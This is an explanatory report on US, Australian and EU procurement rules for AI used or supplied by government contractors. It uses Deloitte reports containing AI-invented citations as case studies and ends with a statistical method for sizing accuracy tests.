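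The OMB memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty (truth-seeking), and they must not slant their answers toward an ideology (neutrality). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Agencies must also require vendors to supply enough information to judge compliance, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors* (2025).

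Truth-seeking is the closest thing to an accuracy requirement in the three memoranda, but a commentary in Lawfare points out that OMB didn't explain how to judge whether an answer is accurate. A model can look up a rainfall figure in the official tables, so the commentary's claim that language models have no mechanism for determining facts is too strong. An agency can measure accuracy by counting a model's wrong answers on a fixed set of questions, but OMB left agencies to decide which questions to use and how many errors to accept.

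### How the Energy Department carried them out

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is an acquisition letter, an instruction to the department's contracting officers. It took effect on May 8, 2026, and covers much more than political neutrality.

When a purchase includes AI, the office that needs it must first assess the likely impact, including data quality, bias testing and human oversight. A high-impact system needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, plus legal and cybersecurity reviews, before the contract is awarded. Solicitations should set minimum accuracy and performance thresholds. The system must undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before it is used in operations.

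The attached clause requires the supplier to document the system's known failure modes and the subjects on which it is less reliable. The supplier must recheck each year that the system complies, and must keep records of accuracy tests in the fields where the government uses it. If the department finds repeated errors, the supplier must correct them at its own expense. The department can withhold payment for violations and record them in the supplier's performance history.

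These terms almost certainly don't apply to an engineering firm's own drainage tool. If they did, the firm would have to report that the tool fails on sites with mixed ground. Officers must put the clause in several kinds of service contract "involving AI systems", including architectural and engineering services, and the supplier must pass it on to subcontractors at every level. But the duties cover only AI "provided under this Contract", and the letter as a whole applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase. A firm that designs a pumping station with its own AI tool provides a design, so even if an officer inserted the clause, the firm would owe the department nothing under it for that tool.

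The letter also excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. The department has promised further guidance on these contracts because it found the policy hard to apply to research.

### The March draft and its duty to disclose

GSA published the first full draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, as part of an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies use to order commercial products and services. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was numbered 552.239-7001, and the clause has kept that number.

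The draft required the contractor to disclose "all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of award and to give 30 days' written notice of any planned material change. This would have covered the consultant's chatbot. *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, read the draft as covering both AI that a contractor provides and AI that it uses in performing the contract. But the draft wasn't entirely consistent, because it told contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", and an officer could reasonably have decided that a contract for a policy study didn't qualify.

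The disclosure would have done little for accuracy. It would have come after the award, too late to affect the choice of supplier, and it wouldn't have covered how the contractor checked the AI's output. On request, the contractor would also have supplied existing commercial documents about the system's known limitations and performance. For a consultancy, those would mostly be the chatbot vendor's general documents, which wouldn't cover how well the chatbot summarizes studies for a particular report.

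Other terms fit internal use badly. The draft required contractors to regularly compare the AI's output with verified factual sources, but it exempted "Data Outputs", which it defined to include whatever the AI generated in performing the contract. A contractor would therefore have had to test the model on reference facts, but not check the AI-generated passages in a report it wrote for the government.

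The draft's "eyes off" rule could have obstructed verification. It limited human review of government data, which included the AI's output, to what was strictly necessary to provide the AI system to the government or respond to incidents. This would sensibly have stopped a vendor's employees from reading officials' conversations with its chatbot. But if a consultancy had used its own chatbot to draft a report, the rule, read literally, would have restricted the consultants from reading their own draft. GSA almost certainly did not intend that, but it suggests that the drafters were thinking of AI that agencies use.

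The draft also banned foreign AI, including individual components, and gave the government a license to use the AI system for any lawful purpose. A firm that subscribes to another company's chatbot has no right to grant such a license. After strong criticism, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause.

### The June draft and government data

GSA published a heavily revised text on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. Its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would proceed by formal rule, by deviation or both.

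The clause would now apply when an LLM processed government data. GSA added exceptions for LLMs embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and for LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. The clause would no longer cover AI other than LLMs, such as a machine-learning model that predicts peak flow.

The revised draft still covered some internal use of LLMs. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a professional services firm that prepares deliverables with another company's LLM. If government data passed through the tool, the clause might apply even if the contract had nothing to do with AI. The firm could have argued that its use was incidental, but GSA hadn't defined "incidental". The draft also extended the clause from Schedule contracts to all GSA contracts.

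The disclosure duty narrowed, and the notice due 30 days after award now concerned whether the contractor had modified or configured the model to comply with foreign law. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that contractors still had to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing an LLM. They also describe four separate flow-down clauses, for companies that develop, operate, integrate or provide services for an LLM. These clauses could give a company duties under a federal contract it had not signed.

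The June draft was stricter on truthfulness, requiring contractors to ensure that their AI followed the Unbiased AI Principles, whereas the March version required only "commercial efforts" to do so. It also tightened the "eyes off" rule by requiring technical controls to prevent staff from viewing government data, which would have worsened the conflict with verification for any consultancy the clause covered.

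### Why the scope shrank

Much of the pressure to narrow the clause came from companies that sell to the government. GSA first asked the public whether the new trigger addressed earlier complaints that the clause was too broad, and it received more than 75 comments over the summer.

The fullest case against covering internal use is the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition represents firms that sell commercial products and services through GSA contracts. It expected contracting officers to apply the vague "incidental" exception cautiously, so that the clause would cover contractors whose employees use AI for drafting, summarizing, research or help with code. For those firms, it argued, the clause's duties would be "disproportionate and inapplicable to the actual risk". It proposed a clear exclusion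 for AI tools used to produce a professional services deliverable, if the contract didn't require the firm to deliver AI and the government hadn't specified the tool.

The coalition's other main argument was that most contractors use or integrate models that other companies built, and can't make those companies change their standard terms, open their logs or guarantee a model's neutrality. Other trade groups took similar positions. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers. PSC (2026), an association of government service contractors, welcomed the narrower June text but wanted its scope clarified and its requirements phased in.

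Civil society groups wanted strong protection for government data, but they objected to the Unbiased AI Principles. A coalition led by EPIC, a privacy organization, called the principles "technically infeasible" and open to political misuse. Groups that might otherwise favor more duties for contractors therefore had a reason to want a narrower clause, since a wider one would have given the government more influence over what AI systems may produce. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which joined the coalition, said that the "really scaled-back version will have significantly fewer harmful effects". No group in this debate clearly pressed for accuracy in the reports that contractors write with AI.

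Federal policy probably pushed the same way. GSA was rewriting its regulations under an executive order that aimed to cut procurement rules. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, tells GSA's purchasing staff that agencies must minimize rules that have no basis in a statute or executive order and aren't essential to sound purchasing. The executive order behind M-26-04 gave GSA such a basis for terms on the LLMs that agencies buy. For contractors' own tools, OMB had only suggested that agencies consider disclosure.

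The coalition had a strong case against applying the whole clause to internal use. A consultancy can't sensibly grant a license to someone else's chatbot or keep its staff from reading their own drafts. The case against requiring only disclosure is much weaker, because a firm can list its AI tools without help from the companies that made them. For internal use, GSA could have kept the disclosure duty, added a requirement to verify output and dropped the rest of the clause.

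### The final clause

GSA issued the final text on September 28, according to the technology reporter Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The text is a class deviation, which applies to all of GSA's purchasing before formal rulemaking. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation. GSA has required it in new solicitations since October 19. Under the general instructions in memo RGO-2026-01, contracting officers may add new clauses to existing contracts if the contractor gets something in return.

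The clause now applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which the LLM is a material feature, and the LLM receives or produces government data. It doesn't apply when the contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems. Wiley Rein, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), calls the clause "self-deleting" in that case, meaning it has no effect even if the contracting officer has included it.

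The clause still covers internal AI if the contractor delivers the tool to the government, if officials can access it, or if the contracting officer identifies it as covered. For example, a consultancy would have to comply if it let agency staff put questions to its research chatbot, but not if it used the chatbot itself to write the same answers and sent them in a report.

| Use of AI | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
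|---|---|---|---|
| An agency buys a chatbot for its staff | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An agency buys a word processor with a built-in LLM | Probably covered | Excluded | Covered if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| A consultant puts agency records into its own chatbot to draft a report | Covered if the officer included the clause | Possibly covered | Excluded unless the officer identifies the tool |
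| An engineering firm sizes drains with a machine-learning tool that isn't an LLM | Covered if the officer included the clause | Excluded | Excluded |

GSA widened the second row again between June and October by expressly including AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It was evidently willing to cover ordinary office software when the government buys it.

When the clause applies, the contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. Within seven calendar days, it must also report any material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or reduces the model's performance or the truthfulness of its output. GSA replaced the four flow-down clauses with a single test based on the subcontractor's work. The main contractor must pass the duties on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government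 data, and must use its best efforts to vet those subcontractors.

The government may run its own automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. It may suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

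### Data protection and accuracy

The clause's title in the June text, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", describes its main purpose. Most of its detailed terms cover who owns the data, who may see it, and what a vendor may do with it. It has fewer terms on accuracy, and they are looser.

The main requirement is that the contractor use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. This is weaker than the June wording, but the change is reasonable because no company can ensure that a language model is always truthful, and a contractor that only resells one has even less control. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the revisions "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But a contractor can make reasonable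 efforts and still supply a model that is often wrong about the agency's subject, and GSA sets no minimum accuracy to prevent this.

An agency that bought an AI assistant for its own engineers could use the government's right to test it on 200 old drainage problems, discover its failures on mixed ground and limit its use. The right covers any factor the government chooses, so a test on one narrow task would qualify. But agencies have no duty to test, and preparing 200 problems with confirmed answers takes time that purchasing offices may not have.

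Validation goes out of date when a vendor changes the model, and the seven-day notice addresses this weakness. If an update lowered a tool's accuracy from 97% to 93%, the tool would make about 70 errors per 1,000 calculations instead of 30. The contractor would have to notify the government only if it identified the change and judged it material. A contractor that had never measured the tool's accuracy would probably miss the drop. The notice therefore works best with firms that already validate their tools, and neither Wiley Rein nor Will describes any duty in the clause to do so.

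The remedies also address the system rather than the damage from a wrong answer. Decommissioning costs are those of removing a tool and moving its work elsewhere. A contractor that has made reasonable efforts isn't in violation when a model gives a wrong answer, so the error alone wouldn't trigger the 72-hour notice.

The Energy Department's letter is much stronger on this point, since it requires validation before operation and calls for accuracy thresholds in solicitations. A supplier selling the same AI tool to two agencies could therefore have to prove its accuracy to Energy but only make reasonable efforts for an agency that ordered through GSA. Neither set of terms would impose any duty on the consultant with a chatbot.

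### Using the clause for internal tools

A contracting officer can extend the clause to a contractor's internal AI tool by identifying it, but must first know the tool exists. Under the March draft, officers would have received that information, although only after award. Now an officer has to think to ask for it, most naturally in the solicitation, and one who doesn't will probably never use the exception.

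Covering the engineering firm's tool might not give the officer what they wanted either. The agency would get a right to test the tool and seven days' notice if it got worse, but the contract would also include terms on data ownership and subcontractors that better suit a chatbot vendor. An officer who mainly cares whether the drainage calculation is right would do better to require a licensed engineer to rework it, which the ordinary contract can do without this clause.

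The exclusion also leaves a gap in data protection. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, wrote in its comments that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA's new flow-down test largely follows that principle, but the internal-use exclusion doesn't. A consultancy that loads an agency's personnel records into its own chatbot handles the same data as a vendor that sells the agency a chatbot, yet the clause covers only the vendor. The agency has other protection for its data, from the privacy terms that M-25-22 requires and from ordinary clauses on confidentiality and information security. But for errors in the consultancy's report, it has only the general terms of the contract and its own review.

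### Beyond GSA

GSA's clause reaches beyond the agency because other departments place orders through GSA contracts, including the Schedule and the OASIS+ contracts for professional services. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in a November 6 update. An agency that runs its own competition follows its own policy, as the Department of Energy does, so a firm working for several departments may face different AI terms in each.

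A single FAR clause would end that variation. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (October 27, 2026) reported calls for the FAR Council to write one, which suggests that no government-wide standard was close. The article also noted that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies themselves use AI to evaluate bids.

GSA still has to put its own clause through formal rulemaking, with another period for public comment. It had announced no dates for the rulemaking when it issued the deviation. During the comment period, anyone who wants contractors to disclose or verify their internal use of AI can argue for that separately from the terms on data and ideology.

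## When AI errors reach the finished work: the Deloitte report in Australia

When procurement rules don't cover a contractor's internal use of AI, an agency depends on the contractor's checks and on its own review before it accepts the work. Both failed in 2025 on a report that Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, wrote for the Australian government. Two departments have since released much of their correspondence with the firm, which shows how invented sources got into the report and what the government could do about them afterwards.

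### The AI the department approved and the AI it didn't

On December 23, 2024, Australia's employment department ordered a review of its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that suspends or cuts jobseekers' welfare payments when they don't meet their obligations. The order, worth about A$440,000, went to Deloitte through a standing panel of management advisory firms. Deloitte had to compare the IT system's code with the legislation and policy behind it, and deliver a statement of assurance and a final report.

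Deloitte proposed using a ChatGPT-based set of tools to help analyze the code, and described the risks and how it would reduce them. The department assessed the proposal and agreed. It licensed the tools itself and ran them in its own cloud account.

Deloitte's staff then used AI for two more tasks that the department hadn't approved. The firm described them in a letter of September 2, 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. Just before issuing the two documents, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house chatbot, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations according to a style guide. For the citations, they gave the tools the full source list and the draft footnotes.

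Both jobs look clerical, which may be why nobody thought to ask the client. However, a language model completing a citation may fill a gap with an invented title. Deloitte told Finance that it had trained the whole team to review AI output against source materials, but it didn't mention testing how well either tool handled citations.

### Two reviews that missed the errors

According to the same letter, staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that one of its officials sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems in the draft on July 1, 2025. Nine were broken footnote links and three concerned page numbers. The department had until the end of July 2 to send any other comments on the report, which was more than 200 pages long, though officials may have seen earlier drafts.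 Deloitte delivered the final version on July 4.

So someone at the department did click on the links. That check catches mistyped addresses, but it couldn't catch the invented works, which had no links. Their footnotes gave an author, title, publisher and page numbers, as they would for a real book, so a reviewer would have had to look up each one.

The department checked the footnotes after the errors became public. Its list covers about 185 footnotes in the two documents and marks 59 entries "Review required". Many of the problems are small, such as a misspelled name or the wrong number for an ombudsman's report, and people make those mistakes without AI. But the checker couldn't find the cited work for more than 20 entries. Two web addresses also ended in stray site names followed by a plus sign and a number, which is how ChatGPT labels groups of sources it has found online. The checker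 marked one of these addresses as accurate.

Checking all 185 footnotes before delivery would have cost roughly A$7,700, less than 2% of the fee. This assumes ten minutes per footnote, or about 31 hours in total, at A$250 an hour.

### How the errors came out

The report had been on the department's website for weeks when Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, read a passage citing a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) quotes him as saying the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted the media, and on August 22 the *Australian Financial Review* put questions to the department and Deloitte.

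Deloitte's explanation changed several times over the next eight weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Deloitte's account |
|---|---|
| August 22, 4:24 p.m. | Proposed telling the press that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources |
| August 22, 8:35 p.m. | Told the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list, and didn't mention AI |
| September 2 | Told Finance that AI tools had caused the errors and that staff had reviewed the output |
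| September 26 | Sent corrected documents, with changes to the body of the report, and stood by every finding |
| October 14 | Apologized through its chief executive and admitted that it hadn't followed its review processes |

The August 22 account stood until August 27, when the newspaper pointed out that the report attributed a quotation to a federal judge that wasn't in the judge's orders. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26, which don't exist in the orders. The case, brought by Deanna Amato, was a leading challenge to "robodebt", the government's scheme for raising welfare debts automatically. The report, which was meant to check an automated welfare system against the law, also misspelled the judge's name and in three places gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

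Deloitte's explanations from September and October are also hard to reconcile. It first told Finance that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with their training and the firm's policies. In its apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". The later account is more believable because admitting the failure was against the firm's interest.

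### What the department could recover

On September 8, Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, in a letter that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also released. Her grounds were that the payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She cited no contract term that required disclosure. Australia has since written model clauses and a disclosure rule for panel suppliers, but in this case the department had to rely on the firm's internal policy.

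Deloitte agreed to repay the money, about 22% of the fee. The department had already accepted and paid for the report, so it could no longer withhold payment. Under the rule for when checking pays, and the same assumed 16-point cut in the risk of a serious error, a refund of this size would justify a A$7,700 check only if the client caught about half of all errors. The wider damage to Deloitte was much larger than the refund. The story made news around the world, and the partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) in the *Australian Financial Review*.

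Rishniw also disputed Deloitte's written statement to Finance that it had advised her department of "the nature and cause of the errors". She replied that Deloitte had apologized for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI, and she asked it to correct the record in writing. Deloitte later accepted that it hadn't told the department about the AI at first.

Finance, meanwhile, was considering whether the matter counted as a "Significant Event" under the panel agreement. Deloitte argued that it didn't, because nothing that had happened had, or could have, a material adverse impact on the matters listed in the relevant clause. As a supplier, Deloitte had an interest in reading the clause narrowly. Six days later Rishniw wrote that the errors created reputational risk for both her department and the firm.

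In October Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about its work. It also asked Deloitte what it had done to make sure its other reports didn't contain similar undetected errors. In December Finance was still examining whether the firm had broken the supplier code of conduct, and employment officials said they could seek more money if it had. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. Removal could be a stronger sanction than the refund, since a large consultancy could lose many contracts.

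### Whether the findings still stood

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations, and the department publicly accepted this. The department's spokesman said that "the substance of the independent review is retained", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of another *Financial Review* article. The same article quotes a critic who thought nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". Greens senator Barbara Pocock wanted Deloitte to refund the whole fee. Labor senator Deborah O'Neill said a partial refund looked like "a partial apology for substandard work", according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

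Deloitte's position is plausible for the technical findings, which rested on the code, interviews and internal documents. A missing law article doesn't change whether the software has defects. Even the Australian Greens relied on these findings, citing the report in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* as confirming that the lawfulness of the system "can't be assured". The critic's point about the core analysis also concerns the tools that the department had approved, which didn't cause the known errors. But Deloitte's letters give no accuracy figures for those tools, so outsiders can judge the code analysis only by trusting the staff who reviewed it.

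The position is weaker for the legal and policy passages, as Deloitte's own corrections show. One correction seems to restore a real source that the AI had garbled, an article by Terry Carney that the report had cited under the wrong title but in the right journal, volume and year. Other corrections seem to substitute different sources. The report cited Crawford's nonexistent book six times, with a different page range each time, and Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same book chapter, without page numbers. It replaced an invented article about regulating the behavior of welfare recipients with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If staff had given the tool a complete list of the sources they had used, they should have been able to restore the right ones. Rudge also noticed that the revised report sometimes replaced a single fake reference with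 five or more new ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims hadn't rested on particular evidence.

The web addresses with ChatGPT's labels also suggest that somebody used a chatbot to find sources, not only to format them. They don't prove it, because a chatbot asked to complete a citation may search the web on its own.

Deloitte's changes to the report's methodology were incomplete too. The firm told the department that it had added a description of the approved AI tools used on the code, but it didn't list a similar disclosure of the AI that had caused the errors. Readers of the revised report could reasonably blame the approved tools for those errors.

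### The health plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025, two months before the Australian report, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page, ten-year staffing plan for its health service. Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote it for nearly C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited at least four research papers that didn't exist or didn't appear to (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*).

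The plan cited a study by Martha MacLeod and colleagues to support its claim that paying nurses to stay costs less in the long run than recruiting and training new ones. When The Independent asked MacLeod, she said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data to do one. Gail Tomblin Murphy told the outlet the same about a paper that supposedly showed local recruitment to be the cheapest strategy. She had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors.

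These errors affect the argument more than most of the Australian ones, because the invented papers were the stated evidence for claims about what saves money. The claims may still be true, but a government choosing between retention bonuses and recruitment would want to know how much each saves. Deloitte Canada still stood by its recommendations. It said that AI "was not used to write the report" and had only supported a few citations, according to Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025).

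The province had paid in eight instalments, which in principle gave it several chances to check the work before paying. The health department responded by asking Deloitte, which had missed the errors, to review all the citations and report back, according to the radio station VOCM. Deloitte also checked its own work in Australia, where it called the second check an "Independent Review" although its own chief risk officer directed it. In both cases the government would have learned more by paying someone else to check the report for a few days.

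The province also had a warning in September 2025, when journalists found false citations in another major government report, on education. This came too late to use in May, but the province could have used it in the autumn. When asked afterwards about reviewing its AI policies, the premier's office said it was "not prioritizing" this. CTV News' *N.L. government pledges strict review on AI use* reported that the government promised a strict review after the health plan.

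### Wrong staff numbers in Wellington

A New Zealand case from 2026 involves wrong numbers rather than invented sources, and its connection to AI is much less certain. In November 2025 Wellington City Council released a report in which Deloitte estimated that the council had 330 more staff than it needed (RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025)). Deloitte had counted some current employees again as vacant positions, treated any job with "project" in its title as a duplicate, and costed part-time staff at full-time salaries. According to a council paper from August 2026, these errors overstated staff costs by NZ$21.5 million. Correcting the known errors reduces the estimated surplus from 330 to 284, and the council warned that other assumptions might also be wrong.

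Mayor Andrew Little then said on the radio that "large chunks" of the NZ$435,000 report were "written by AI", but gave no details (Wong (2026), in *Mayor*). Deloitte had said the week before that it uses AI where appropriate, that a person has to sign off any analysis, and that it was satisfied with the report's conclusions. People also double-count spreadsheet rows without AI, so the mayor's remark isn't enough to show that AI caused this error.

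The case is still useful because the errors changed the main recommendation and the client had the data to catch them. Comparing the headcount with the council's payroll would probably have exposed the double counting in an afternoon. The PSA, a union that opposed the job cuts, pointed out that the report's small print warned readers to validate its assumptions and not to rely on them for decisions. If so, Deloitte had left verification to the client, which published the number before checking it.

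### Why the known cases are mostly about citations

The errors that have come to light are mainly in reports, not in engineering designs or software. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases from around the world, all involving AI-generated text or citations in official documents. This pattern may reflect how people find errors more than where AI makes them. A false citation is unusually easy to catch in a public report, because anyone can search for the title and the supposed author can deny having written it. An engineering firm's drainage calculation for a depot normally stays in a project file, where no outside expert reads it, and a runoff coefficient has no supposed author who could disown it.

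Software falls somewhere in between, because a program can pass the agency's tests and still apply a rule wrongly for years. The Australian department had hired Deloitte to look for roughly this kind of problem.

Agencies also can't assume that a contractor's supporting records are genuine. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports that a US appeals board made that finding in August 2026. The case concerns possible fraud rather than careless work, but a firm that can generate convincing invoices can do the same with logs of its reviews.

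## Contract terms that require validated and auditable AI use

When Australia's employment department asked Deloitte for a refund, it cited no contract term on disclosing AI use. The government has since written terms for suppliers' own use of AI, which cover consent, checking and records but not testing. Governments already have testing terms for the AI systems they buy, and a buyer can adapt many of them to the tools a contractor uses.

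### Which terms are compulsory

The Department of Finance added AI terms to the quote and order forms for its two big panels, one for management advice and one for staffing. The department's *Schedule 6* (2025), the order form for recruitment services, requires agencies to insert one of two options. The first allows the supplier to use AI that the agency has approved, but requires it to check the output and keep records. The second prohibits the supplier from using AI.

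Agencies have some ways around this. Most federal bodies must buy management advice through the panel, apart from a small allowance, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026). The guide also says they are expected to use the panel's order form, *Schedule 6*, but the form states that using it is not mandatory. Officials who use the updated form have to answer the question about AI, but they can still leave AI out by writing a different order.

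The order terms closely follow the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) optional model clauses for sellers that use AI in their services. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), lawyers at JWS, write in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* that they expect other customers to copy the clauses at least in part.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations went further with its *Third-Party AI Assessment Framework* (2025), issued in September, the month the department asked Deloitte for a refund. Organizations that deliver services for the department may use AI to do so only if their contract permits it and the department approves the particular use in writing. The framework seems to be written mainly for employment service providers.

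Two other sets of terms cover AI that contractors supply. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* is a full contract for buying AI as a cloud service. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that public bodies can attach to a contract for an AI system. A lighter version of these clauses covers systems that aren't high-risk, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

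| Terms | Must buyers use them? | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| Australian panel order forms | Expected, not compulsory, but the updated form requires a choice on AI | AI that suppliers use in their work |
| DTA model clauses for services | No | AI that suppliers use in their work |
| Employment department framework | Yes, for organizations that deliver its services | AI used in delivering those services |
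| DTA contract template | No | AI systems that agencies buy |
| EU model clauses | No | AI systems that public bodies buy |

### Consent to named tools and tasks

Under the first option in the order form, the supplier fills in a table with each AI system's name, purpose and extent of use, the government data it will handle, and the oversight measures. The supplier may then use AI only as the approved table describes. If Deloitte's order had contained such a table, it would have listed the approved tools for code analysis, and staff who used ChatGPT to complete citations would have broken the contract.

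To comply, a firm has to copy the approved table into its project instructions and make sure staff follow it, for example by blocking unapproved chatbots on work computers. Blocking won't stop someone from using one on a personal phone, but it makes accidental breaches less likely.

The order form defines AI very broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or predictions. A word processor's autocomplete probably qualifies, so a firm that accepted the no-AI option could breach it by typing a document with autocomplete on. A buyer could fix this by exempting spelling and grammar tools. It shouldn't exempt every task that looks clerical, because that would also exempt citation formatting.

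Approval can also take too long. Mallesons points out that the DTA's consent clause would cover background research and help with coding, and that reviewing every use could delay a large project. The employment department requires a separate application for each use and doesn't accept efficiency alone as a justification. That may suit tools that affect jobseekers, but it would rule out most of a consultancy's reasons for using AI. For ordinary reports, a buyer could approve groups of tasks, such as summarizing documents it supplies, and promise to answer new requests within five working days.

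Agencies can also make the opposite mistake of approving AI use too readily. The user guide reminds them that excluding AI could increase delivery time and project costs, but the same passage does not mention that checking AI output also takes time and money.

### Validation before use

The order form requires "quality assurance checks" on AI output, which is verification, but its AI terms don't require the supplier to find out beforehand how often the tool gets the task wrong.

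The EU clauses have the best wording on validation. They require the supplier to test the system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The DTA template includes an optional requirement to report the test methods, the result of each test case and the causes of any failures. For contractors' own tools, the nearest equivalent is the employment department's framework, which asks applicants for evidence that the system is accurate and has been tested and validated.

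A contract term on the supplier's internal use of AI could require the supplier to test each tool before relying on it, using a random sample of similar past work whose answers a qualified person has confirmed. The supplier would give the agency the error rate and a list of the failures. The contract would have to define what counts as an error. For the drainage calculation, it might be a peak flow more than 5% from the right answer. For a report, it might be a cited work that doesn't exist or doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

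A contract term that requires validated AI fails if the buyer doesn't fill in the numbers the AI must meet. The EU model clauses leave accuracy levels to an annex that the buyer completes for each contract. Sanchez-Graells argues that model clauses can't achieve much more until someone invests in a library of developed options for the annexes. An official with no engineering training will probably fill an empty annex with "appropriate accuracy", which any firm can claim to meet.

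### How many items to test

Suppose a tool gets each item wrong with probability p. The chance that it gets n randomly chosen items all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 items and no errors, p is about 1%, so the firm can state with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. A tool with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 items.

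A test that finds errors needs to be larger to support the same limit:

| Errors found | Items needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The engineering firm that found six failures in 200 old projects could claim only that its tool's error rate was below about 6%.

A zero-error rule rejects many good tools. A tool that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a 300-item test. If the contract allowed three errors in 773 items, the same tool would pass about 46% of the time. To reject fewer good tools, a buyer has to accept a larger, more expensive test or a looser limit.

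The calculation depends on five assumptions:

- **The sample is random and drawn from the kind of work in the contract.** If a tenth of the sites have mixed ground, a sample of 300 includes about 30 of them, and 30 clean results support only "under 10%" for that type of site.
- **Errors on different items are independent.** Three hundred calculations for near-identical car parks tell the firm little more than a handful would.
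- **The checker notices every error.** If the checker catches only 80% of errors, 300 apparently clean items support a limit of 1.25%.
- **The firm reports every attempt.** A tool with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 300-item tests.
- **The tool stays the same.**

A contract can deal with most of these problems. The agency can pick the sample from a list of the firm's past projects, set a minimum number of items of each difficult type, and require the firm to report failed tests as well as the one it passed.

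A tool that passes still needs verification. If a project contains 70 calculations and the tool is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 50%.

### When the model changes

A firm that got 300 clean results from the spring version of a model and 50 from the autumn version can't claim 350 for the autumn version. The vendor may have changed how the model reads a site plan, and the spring results don't show whether it did. For the autumn version, which the firm now uses, the 50 clean results support an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate.

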